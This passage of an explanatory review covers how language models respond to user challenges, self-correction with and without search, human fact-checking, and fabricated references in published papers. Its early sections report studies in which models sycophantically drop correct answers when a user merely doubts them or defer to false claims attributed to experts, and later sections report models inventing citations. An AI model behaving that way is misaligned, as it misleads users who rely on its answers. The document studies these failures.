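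Extra talk accounted for part of this, since two harmless clarifications lowered accuracy to 51.0%. But the new errors often contained the requirement that the user had rejected or replaced. The models seem to have mistaken things the user had only mentioned for instructions.

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

Users are nearly always right about what they want, but they may be wrong about facts, and a model that accepts every correction will replace right answers with wrong ones. Researchers call this excessive deference sycophancy. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which simply asking "are you sure?" changed a model's answer 46% of the time, averaged across ten models and seven tasks.

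The best current models are much better at resisting mistaken objections, at least where they can check the facts themselves. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frameworks in many bridges and roofs, along with a question from a student who insisted that the work was wrong. Gemini 4 Argon upheld the correct solution 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, GPT-5.6 Luna 76%, and GLM-5.3-Flash only 46.5%. Some failures reflect weak engineering skills more than deference, because the weaker models could not solve some of the problems.

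A model could get a perfect score on such a test by never changing its mind, which would make it useless to correct. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, therefore counted the benefits of a challenge as well as the harm. He asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then told them, whatever they had answered, that he didn't think it was right. If a model is right at first on a share *a* of the questions, abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, the challenge changes its accuracy by

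(1 − a) × c − a × k

Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B got 66% right at first. With room for a long reply, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it lost about 90 right answers and gained about 147, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. When Lee cut its replies off after 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. The user supplied no evidence in either case, so the improvement came from the model working through the question again.

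The same challenge would hurt a more accurate model. A model that was right 90% of the time, with the same two rates, would gain 43 correct answers and lose 122. At these rates, a challenge helps only a model that is right less than about 76% of the time. More accurate models therefore lose more by yielding to baseless doubts, and they need a way to tell such doubts from good objections.

### Telling good corrections from bad ones

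That is hard to achieve by making a model more or less likely to change its answers. In a version of the test that allowed no reasoning before the final answer, Lee altered the internal activity of Qwen3-4B until it no longer abandoned any right answers. The share of wrong answers it corrected then fell from 13.8% to 1.5%, and its accuracy did not improve.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar tradeoff between two current Anthropic models. They added a claim to factual questions and attributed it either to the user or to a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was right and the claim was wrong; in the other half, it was the reverse. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time against 78%), but it also adopted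 the credible source's position much less often (27% against 98%).

Each model followed the credible source roughly 1.3 times as often as it followed the user, so in relative terms the two models distinguished between the sources about equally well. System prompts that told models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept claims from credible sources.

Shapira and colleagues argue that models are sycophantic because they treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight. The usual explanation is that training rewards models for pleasing people, but if that were the only cause, models should defer less when the user cannot see their answers. Telling models that only an independent grader would see what they wrote made little difference. Treating assertions as evidence would explain why suppressing sycophancy also suppresses useful corrections. It also leaves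 models open to being misled, because the "expert" in these experiments was only a description in the prompt, and some of the claims attributed to one were false.

A fair test therefore has to include corrections with and without evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) asks a model the same question in four ways: on its own, with an unsupported claim from the user, with a document that supports a different answer, and with both. A model fails if it follows the unsupported claim or ignores the document.

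### What training has changed

The clearest progress is in coding. Because Chen and colleagues adapted their tasks from those of Laban and colleagues, the results allow a rough comparison between GPT-4.1, from 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna, from 2026:

| Task | GPT-4.1, one message | GPT-4.1, several turns | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6% | 72.6% | 96.0% | 93.0% |
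| Math | 91.7% | 70.7% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Database queries | 93.0% | 46.0% | 94.4% | 43.0% |
| Using software tools | 94.7% | 62.9% | 86.5% | 41.4% |

Luna lost only three points on code when the instructions came in pieces, compared with 24 for GPT-4.1. Chen and colleagues think recent work on conversational coding may explain this. The lower scores on databases and tools may not be a real decline, because the 2026 test scored only the final answer, while the earlier one stopped at the first correct answer.

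More targeted training also helps. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can make it better at choosing when to ask for help. Chen and colleagues trained models to keep track of what a user still wants. They gave one copy of a model the complete, up-to-date task in a single message. A second copy saw the whole conversation, including the rejected suggestions, and learned to answer as the first would. This raised accuracy by an average of 10.8 points across four open models. The method works because the user's final decision determines the task. But a user who corrects a fact may be wrong, so training a model to handle such corrections requires examples in which somebody has established whether the user was right.

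## Editing and fact-checking, by people and by models with search

Magazine fact-checkers and encyclopedia editors try to check whether a statement is true before most readers see it. Ben had only Ana's word about the baby, but a fact-checker can ask to see the birth record.

### Checking an article claim by claim

Some magazines, including The New Yorker, give an almost finished article to a fact-checker who had no part in writing it. The writer hands over notes, recordings, documents and phone numbers for the people in the story. Brooke Borel describes the procedure in her handbook *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking* (2016). The checker marks every statement that could be wrong, including the spelling of names, and looks for the best source for each. Many sources are people, so the checker phones them and goes through the facts again. If a source contradicts the draft, the checker proposes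 a change and settles the wording with the writer and editor.

Magazine fact-checking relies partly on a second person's judgement, since a checker may notice that a story makes no sense. But it relies mainly on outside evidence, because a checker can't mark a statement as checked just because it is plausible. Magazines rarely publish counts of the errors their checkers find, so the best-documented cases are those where checking failed.

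In December 2018, the German news magazine Der Spiegel, which had one of the world's largest fact-checking departments, revealed that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people, quotations and scenes in at least 14 articles. The checkers could compare his dates and place names with reference works, but they had little except his own account to confirm a conversation that only he had witnessed. Juan Moreno, who was working with him on an article about a militia at the US–Mexico border, became suspicious and found two of the men Relotius had supposedly interviewed, who said they had never met Relotius. Moreno's superiors at first doubted him rather than Relotius.

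In terms of the earlier formula, no in-house checker could see these errors, so hiring more checkers would have made little difference. Moreno got further because he found new evidence. He also had a strong reason to look for it, since his name was on the article.

### Wikipedia and Britannica

On Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, volunteers correct one another's changes; there is no separate fact-checking department. Under its rules, they are supposed to rely on published sources.

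In 2005 the journal Nature compared the accuracy of science entries in Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. Jim Giles reported the results in *Internet Encyclopaedias Go Head to Head*. Experts reviewed pairs of entries on the same topic without knowing which encyclopedia each came from. In the 42 usable reviews, they found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica.

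Britannica demanded a retraction in a reply called *Fatally Flawed* (2006), complaining that Nature had sent reviewers excerpts, and in some cases text that was not from the encyclopedia at all, and had not verified the errors they reported. Nature's editors refused. They pointed out that the reviewers had not known which encyclopedia an entry came from, so any mistakes they made should have affected both equally. This answers the complaint about the reviewers well, but the complaint about the texts less well, because shortening an entry can introduce omissions.

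The comparison also shows little about how much the checking contributed, since nobody counted the errors in first drafts. The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested the checking more directly in *Early Response to False Claims in Wikipedia* (2008), by adding small false claims to entries about philosophers. Between a third and a half of the claims were gone within 48 hours, and he then removed the rest. More might have disappeared with time, though perhaps not from entries that few people read.

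Wikipedia entries can be very accurate where experts have an interest in the subject. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, compared entries on 100 common drugs with pharmacology textbooks. They rated the entries 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. Like the people who described the hospital tour from memory, Wikipedia's editors left out far more than they got wrong.

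### Turning the routine into an algorithm

A program can follow much of the fact-checker's routine if a language model does the reading and a search engine supplies the evidence. This is one form of tool-augmented checking, in which a model uses search, retrieved documents or executed code instead of its own recall. Suppose a model has written, about an invented lighthouse, "Henrik Voss built the Orla Lighthouse in 1871, and he also designed its harbor wall." The program would work through the sentence like this:

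1. **Split it into claims.** Voss built the lighthouse; its construction dates from 1871; he also designed its harbor wall.
2. **Make each claim self-contained.** A search engine can't tell who "he" is, so the last claim becomes "Henrik Voss designed the harbor wall at Orla."
3. **Search.** The model turns the claims into questions, such as "When was the Orla Lighthouse built?"
4. **Compare.** The port's history page names Voss as the builder but says that the work lasted from 1871 to 1878. Nothing turns up about the harbor wall.
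5. **Revise.** The sentence now begins "Henrik Voss built the Orla Lighthouse between 1871 and 1878."

Voss may have designed the harbor wall without anyone mentioning this online, or the model may have made up the claim. The program can delete the claim, mark it as doubtful or leave it alone.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the first systems that used search to check and correct a model's text. Google's PaLM model wrote questions about the text, and the system took the most relevant passage that Google Search found for each. PaLM edited the text only if it judged that the passage and the text implied different answers, so claims that the search neither supported nor contradicted usually stayed in. On factual answers that PaLM had written, the share of sentences fully supported by the evidence rose from 35.4% to 43.4%.

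An editor can easily get a bigger gain than this by ruining the text. It could reach 100% by replacing the whole answer with a page from the web. An older system that Gao and colleagues tested reached 48.3%, but it often lost the original intent by dropping sentences. It preserved that intent in only 16% of the texts, compared with 90% for RARR.

The model sometimes made mistakes when it used search results to edit a text. One text correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC. The model found a page inviting people to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another text, it corrected the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands to four but kept the conclusion that he can count to five on one hand.

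The wording of a search also affects what it finds. When RARR searched with the statement that California produces the most peaches, it found an article that supported it. When it searched with the neutral question of which state produces the most, it found a newer article that named South Carolina. Gao and colleagues present the neutral question as a way to avoid confirmation bias. But US Department of Agriculture statistics put California first by a wide margin, so the question seems to have led RARR to replace a true statement with a false one. Gao and colleagues are still right to warn more broadly that a claim can match its source and be wrong.

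### Did the program beat human checkers?

In *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) used similar steps to grade answers instead of revising them. Their program, SAFE, splits an answer into individual facts, searches Google several times for each, and labels each one as supported or not. They compared its labels for about 16,000 facts with labels that crowd workers had given in an earlier project. The labels matched for 72% of the facts. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 cases and the crowd workers in 19. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

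If SAFE and the crowd workers were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would have been right about 93% of the time (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76) and the crowd workers about 77%. Both figures are probably too high, because a person and a program can make the same mistake.

Wei and colleagues at first called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus objected that beating underpaid crowd workers is not the same as beating professional fact-checkers, and a later version of the paper claims only that such programs can outperform crowd workers. The crowd workers also had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so SAFE's advantage may come partly from having more evidence available rather than from greater skill. We don't know how SAFE would compare with a magazine's fact-checker, who can phone people.

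### Rereading without new evidence

All these systems do two things at once. They make the model look at its answer again, and they give it something new to look at. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, separated the two. ChatGPT answered a question step by step, criticized its answer in the light of search results, and rewrote it, for up to three rounds. In a second version, the model had to write its own evidence instead of searching. The scores are percentages of exactly correct answers, on 500 questions from each set:

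| Question set | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |

Most of the gain on every set came from the search. For math, the tool was a code interpreter, which ran the model's program and returned the output or an error message. ChatGPT made most of its gain on grade-school problems without this feedback, with its score rising from 72.5% to 77.0% without it and to 78.2% with it. But an older model, text-davinci-003, got worse without the feedback and better with it.

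The best-known results on rereading were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 grade-school math problems and try again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. It rose to 97.5% only when the researchers used the answer key to stop the model from changing answers that were already right. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used an answer key in the same way, which isn't possible when the correct answer is unknown.

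In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and five models answer questions, then review their answers without any new information. On a multiple-choice math test, the people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while the models' accuracy barely changed. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, went from 94.8% to 95.3%. When the task was to guess a film reviewer's rating from the review, the people's errors shrank and every model's grew. Most of the models tested are old, but Tao and colleagues report the same pattern for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

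However, people had more room to improve. On the film ratings, their average error after revising was still larger than most models' error before revising. The instructions, which asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating, may also have caused some of the harm. When the researchers told the models to change a rating only if they could identify a specific error, the harm shrank but did not disappear.

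Tao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about an answer without outside information. The people in their own experiment improved without any, and so did some of the models tested on logic puzzles in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle required the model to make several variables true or false so that a long formula came out true. Finding a solution is hard, but it's easy to check one by plugging in the values. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 75.6% of the puzzles at first and 93.6% after a second look, without changing any correct answer to a wrong one.

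On expert-level questions from a range of academic fields, the same procedure helped much less. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answer to 10.6% of the questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on another 9.3%, for a net gain of about one percentage point. This is probably because a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check an answer, and a second look gives the model time to use it, whereas rereading can't correct a fact the model has learned wrong, such as somebody's birthday.

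Models also seem to correct their own errors less often than errors presented as someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that Tsui tested 14 open models on errors in their own answers and on identical errors shown to them as someone else's. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own answers that they could correct when the errors were presented as someone else's. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B judged its own flawed reasoning correctly 17.3% of the time and another model's 44.1% of the time. That gap is weaker evidence, because a model's own mistakes are likely to be ones it finds hard to see. Tsui's comparison avoids this problem by using the same errors both times. It suggests that opening a new conversation and presenting a draft as someone else's could help even without search, though the models tested were not reasoning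 models.

### Finding the evidence and using it

Developers report much lower error rates for models that can search. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the company's tests before the model's release in August 2025. With web browsing, the reasoning version got fewer than 5% of its factual claims wrong on questions resembling those of real users. Without browsing, it gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI had chosen to be difficult. The gap overstates the benefit of search because the two tests used different questions.

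To measure the benefit properly, researchers have to hold the question fixed and vary the evidence. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, did this with open models, whose weights anyone can download. They recorded a wrong answer that each model gave from memory. In some runs, they put this answer back into the conversation before the model searched about 100,000 documents. The model saw a title and a short preview of each result and chose which pages to open.

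Putting the page with the answer at the top of the results often failed because the model didn't open it. Listing 20 results per search instead of five brought up more of the right documents but raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. Showing the model the decisive passage directly, rather than an irrelevant passage on a similar topic, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, though on only about 25 questions. Even with that passage, Nemotron kept searching until it ran out of attempts and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

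A larger experiment gave the models the relevant passages from the start instead of a search tool. Nemotron's accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation already contained its own confident wrong answer, and 32.9 points lower when the user insisted on that answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, and it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake. Outside evidence reduces the deference described earlier but does not remove it.

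Weaker models may also call a tool and then ignore its results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead when it had a link-checking tool. The figure for GPT-5-nano was 7.5%, because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

### When the supplied information is wrong

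A model that always followed its sources would repeat their errors, so a good checker also has to know when to distrust what it is given. In the first test in *Thinking Outside the Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three recent models step-by-step plans for tasks in math, coding, web search and office software, and built a plausible mistake into some of the plans. The faulty plans lowered every model's score on every type of task, by 2 to 43 percentage points.

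The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on online shopping tasks that came with faulty plans. They first trained it to imitate successful purchases made despite such plans, then rewarded it for succeeding by any route. To test whether its caution about plans carried over to other kinds of information, they asked it questions about past work on websites and in business software. Each question came with a short memory note, which the model could check against an archive. Some notes were accurate, while others contained one false detail that led to a wrong answer.

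| Version of the model | Correct with accurate note | Used archive with accurate note | Correct with corrupted note | Used archive with corrupted note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.6% | 72.2% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| After imitation | 92.2% | 72.2% | 14.4% | 72.2% |
| After imitation and rewards | 94.4% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 74.4% |

Before training, the model checked corrupted notes less often than accurate ones. After both stages, it checked the corrupted ones more often, which is impressive given that the training had nothing to do with memory. But accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 13.3%, or three more correct answers in 90 attempts (30 questions, three attempts each).

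Checking the archive was necessary but not sufficient. Every correct answer to a question with a corrupted note came from an attempt that used the archive, but when the model had no note, it searched the archive every time and still got only 21–29% of the answers right. Training had made the model less likely to accept bad information, but not much better at finding what it needed.

### Simple rules and a language model

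Catching some errors doesn't require a search or a language model. A few lines of code can count the words in an abstract or detect that Table 2 comes before Table 1. *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (Ozaki, 2026) compared this kind of program with 17 open models that a journal could run on its own desktop computer. Such models may appeal to editors, who often can't send unpublished manuscripts to an outside company.

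The test manuscript contained 40 planted violations of a real journal's instructions to authors. The best model found 36 in 12 minutes, and a 220-line program with no AI found 31 in under a tenth of a second. The model found nine that the program missed, and the program found the four that the model missed, so together they found all 40. On a corrected version of the manuscript, the model raised one false alarm and the program raised none.

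Without the program for comparison, the model would have seemed to contribute 36 detections instead of nine. Ozaki judged that only four of those nine required interpreting a sentence. Software that could read the manuscript's layout would probably have caught another three, one needed a database lookup, and one concerned where a section belonged. The program also found, by comparing numbers, that the tables were out of order, which no model noticed in any of the 62 test runs.

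The two checkers' mistakes overlapped very little, and none of the 40 violations escaped both. If their mistakes had been independent, about one violation would have escaped both (0.10 × 0.225 × 40 = 0.9). Similar checkers lack this sort of independence, which came here from combining two quite different methods.

The program's score may overstate its ability, though. An AI system, Claude Code, wrote the manuscript, planted the violations and wrote the program, and Ozaki reviewed its work. Real authors may break the rules in ways that are harder to catch with code. Most of the violations also concerned form. When Ozaki tested the models on scientific consistency, one manuscript described a 200-nanosecond simulation as capturing a process that takes 2.5 milliseconds, and only one of the 17 models flagged the error.

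### What search does not cure

Assistants with web search still make many mistakes about the news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest study of the problem. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The BBC's results had improved since a first round some months earlier.

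An answer could be true and still count toward the 45% if it credited the wrong outlet, so the figure is not a plain error rate. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because assistants compete with them for readers. They did not rate any articles by people for comparison. The assistants date from mid-2025, and current ones may well do better. But more searching would not necessarily prevent some of the failures. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died. Thousands of web pages still describe him that way, and a model has to use their dates to rule them out.

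Better accuracy can also make people less careful. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that retrieval has made answers more accurate, though not completely, and that the remaining errors are harder to spot because they sound convincing. Even a reporter who covered AI for a living missed such errors, and he lost his job after publishing quotations that an AI had invented. Most users face no such penalty. A March 2026 paper cited by Axios found that service workers fail to check what AI writes for them mainly because nobody is watching for errors.

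## Citations and whether sources support them

Readers never see the notes that a magazine's writer shows the fact-checker before publication, but a citation gives them a similar way to check. If the reporter in the earlier example writes that the bridge opened in 1937 and cites the newspaper from the opening day, a reader can look up the newspaper instead of trusting the reporter.

A citation can fail in two ways. The newspaper may be real but say only that workers had finished the towers. This is a quotation error, in which a real source does not support the claim it is cited for. Or the newspaper may never have existed, which makes the citation a fabricated reference. Researchers have counted quotation errors in medical journals since the 1980s, but large counts of fabricated references began only after language models came into wide use.

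### How often sources fail to support the claim

Researchers find quotation errors by choosing citations from published articles and comparing the claims with the sources. They call an error major if the source contradicts the claim, is unrelated to it or otherwise fails to support it. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) gives the example of an article that cited a paper by Lowe to show that alcohol raises the risk of esophageal cancer, although Lowe's paper was about treatment and did not discuss causes. A minor error leaves the main point intact, as when an article mentions 42 patients and the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

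*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies of this kind and estimated an error rate of 25.4%. Mogull (2017) put the rate at 14.5%. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) updated the 2015 review with newer studies and estimated a rate of 16.9%.

| Review | Studies | All errors | Major | Minor | Errors divided by |
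|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 28 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 11.5% | mostly references in the list |
| 2017 | 15 | 14.5% | about 9% | about 5% | citations in the text |
| 2025 | 46 | 16.9% | 8.0% | 7.8% | citations in the text |

Most of the apparent progress in the table comes from the difference in the last column. An article often cites the same reference more than once, about 1.66 times on average in the studies Mogull used for this estimate. Suppose 100 references produce 166 citations in the text, and 24 of those citations are wrong. Most of the early studies would have divided 24 by 100 and reported an error rate of 24%. Mogull would have divided by 166 and reported 14.5%. He also left out cases where an article cited a review instead of the original research, which some studies count as errors.

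Baethge and Jergas switched to a similar denominator for their 2025 review. With it, the rate for their original 28 studies was 17.0%, almost the same as for all 46, and they found no trend in citations published between 1984 and 2022. Both reviews imply about six major errors in an article with 50 references, which is 11.9% of the 50 references or 8.0% of the 78 citations they would typically produce.

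These rates are approximate. Nearly half of the 46 studies did not report how many citations they had examined, so Baethge and Jergas estimated it. Those studies had a lower error rate (12.7%) than the others (21.5%), which may mean that the estimates were too high. Raters also disagree about what counts as a minor error. In one study that Jergas and Baethge describe, agreement on minor errors was only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. The figures for major errors are probably more dependable.

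Authors, reviewers and editors had missed all of these errors, since the articles were already in print. Nobody counted the errors they caught beforehand, so the studies don't give a detection rate. But the error rate has barely moved in nearly four decades, which suggests that few people open the sources before publication.

### How citations can turn a hypothesis into a fact

A set of citations can mislead even when most of them are accurate. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the fibers. Greenberg searched the medical database PubMed for English-language papers on the claim, found 242, and mapped the 675 citations they used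 to support their statements about it.

Ten of the papers reported experiments directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, and six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected fibers in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Much like the students who read four planted lists of household objects, readers who met the claim in many papers could not easily see that the agreement had a single origin.

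Review articles made the claim look better supported than it was. If one paper cites a second, and the second cites a third, Greenberg counts a path from the first to the third. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones, and 63% of all paths ran through a single review that contained no data on the claim. Supportive citations had grown sevenfold since 1996, but supportive paths had grown 777-fold, because each new citation of a review added paths through all the chains of citations behind it.

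Some authors also changed what their sources said. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Another paper found no beta amyloid in three of five patients, and in only a few fibers of the other two. Three later papers cited it as support for the claim, and over the next ten years those citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

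Greenberg did not show that the claim was false. He also studied only one claim, chosen for its importance to patients, so his results don't show how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar analysis that found the same pattern in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network built from 51 follow-up studies, an article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations.

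### References to works that do not exist

Fabricated references are older than ChatGPT. *GhostCite* (2026) describes one in a paper from USENIX Security 2022, a computer security conference. That paper cited "Heimdallr", supposedly published at another conference the year before, but the researchers searched that conference's complete proceedings and found no such paper. Language models produce such references easily because titles, surnames and journal names follow regular patterns. A 2025 paper at NeurIPS, an AI conference, cited an article by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" that appears in no major database.

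In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit as a letter in The Lancet. Their program went through nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published since January 2023 and checked the 97.1 million references that carried an identifying number. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the program used the number to fetch the official record of the cited work, then compared the record with the reference. If they differed in more than formatting, it searched for the work in four databases. It counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained the work.

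The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for early 2026. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. But in a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, all tailored to the article's narrow topic and attributed to real urologists.

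Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to an announcement by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works. Many publishers may not have known about the problem, because the audit had not yet been published.

About 91% of the references the program flagged were fabricated, which would leave some 360 false alarms. The researchers did not estimate how many fabrications it missed, as Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes. The increase is more certain than the total, because a constant rate of false alarms would make the increase look smaller. Its cause is less clear. Language models are the obvious explanation, but the researchers also mention paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, and changes in which journals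 the database includes.

### Why another audit found far more

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that papers in four online collections contained 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025 alone. That is 36 times as many as Topaz's team found in three years, although each team examined about 2.5 million papers.

The choice of papers explains only part of the gap. Three of Zhao's four collections consist of preprints, which authors post online before peer review. But the fourth, PubMed Central, also supplied Topaz's papers and accounted for nearly two-thirds of Zhao's estimate for August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of the references in PubMed Central papers did not exist. Topaz's figures imply a rate of about 0.013% among the references checked in the last quarter of 2025, roughly a twentieth as high.

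Topaz's team skipped about 28 million references that had no identifying number. An invented work has no number of its own, so the program could catch a fabricated reference only if the reference carried another work's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that the most blatant fakes are probably among the skipped references.

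Zhao and colleagues looked up the title of every reference, with or without a number. Even before language models, some titles could not be matched because of typing errors or gaps in the databases. They used the share of unmatched titles from that period as a baseline and counted only the excess above it as fabricated. This let them estimate the total without deciding which references were fake.

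This method assumes that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at the same level. If authors had begun citing more obscure reports, for instance, it would count some of those as fabrications. But such a change would not easily explain why the unmatched share was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply in all four collections. Topaz's total is probably much too low, while Zhao's is closer to the right scale but less certain.

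Zhao and colleagues also estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references in papers submitted to arXiv, a preprint site, got past its moderators. In biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of such references remained in the published version, so peer review, editing and the authors' revisions together removed only about one in seven.

Papers with more authors had fewer nonexistent references, as one would expect if coauthors check one another's work. Experience may also explain some of the difference, since researchers who cited nonexistent works had usually published less.

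### A checker with more errors than the authors

Automated audits usually flag far more references than are fabricated. For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched 17,842 papers from three conference series on language technology. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, but when they checked these by hand, they found fabricated references in only 295. The number of papers with fabricated references rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. About 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of those with four.

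The databases contain errors too. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229 references, was correct in the papers and wrong only in the publisher's data. The researchers also confirmed three fabricated references at the field's main symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

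In one audit, the checker's errors accounted for nearly all of the result. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no identifiable work. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures. In November, İlter withdrew the result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) and replaced it with 0.14%.

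The first program had extracted the references from PDF files, and extraction often loses the spaces between words. A DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, would run into the text after it, so the lookup failed and the program reported the identifier as invented. The program also mistook pieces of tables for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. For the new audit, İlter took the references from the papers' source files, stopped counting a failed lookup as evidence that a work did not exist, and reviewed the doubtful cases. Only 13 of 9,012 references were fabricated.

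The original program had flagged none of the 13 fabricated citations, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read. None of the 939 citations it had flagged was fabricated. The new program automatically confirmed that 652 of them were real works, and another 208 did not match any reference in the source files.

The new figure also depends heavily on one checker. Claude helped prepare the verdicts on the doubtful cases, İlter reviewed them, and no second person checked them independently. The papers came from a single field and a period of about four months, so the 0.14% figure may not apply to other fields or periods.

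When fabricated references are this rare, even a much better program would flag mostly genuine ones. Suppose that 14 of 10,000 references are fabricated, and that a program finds all 14 but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 114 references, of which 100 are genuine. Counting every flag as a fabrication would give about eight times the true number.

### Looking up a reference

An automated checker first has to find out whether the source exists. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that the core of his team's method is "a binary check against four databases". A program can compare a title, author list and identifier with stored records without understanding what the work is about.

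In practice, the tools that do this still make many mistakes. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand. Of these, 33 had problems, such as incorrect titles, mismatched authors or no trace of the work:

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
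| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The references came from only three documents, one of which contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the ranking could easily change on a larger test. But all five tools flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr mostly blame clerical difficulties, such as misread PDFs and works missing from the databases. Better files and fuller databases would remove many of these errors even if the AI didn't improve.

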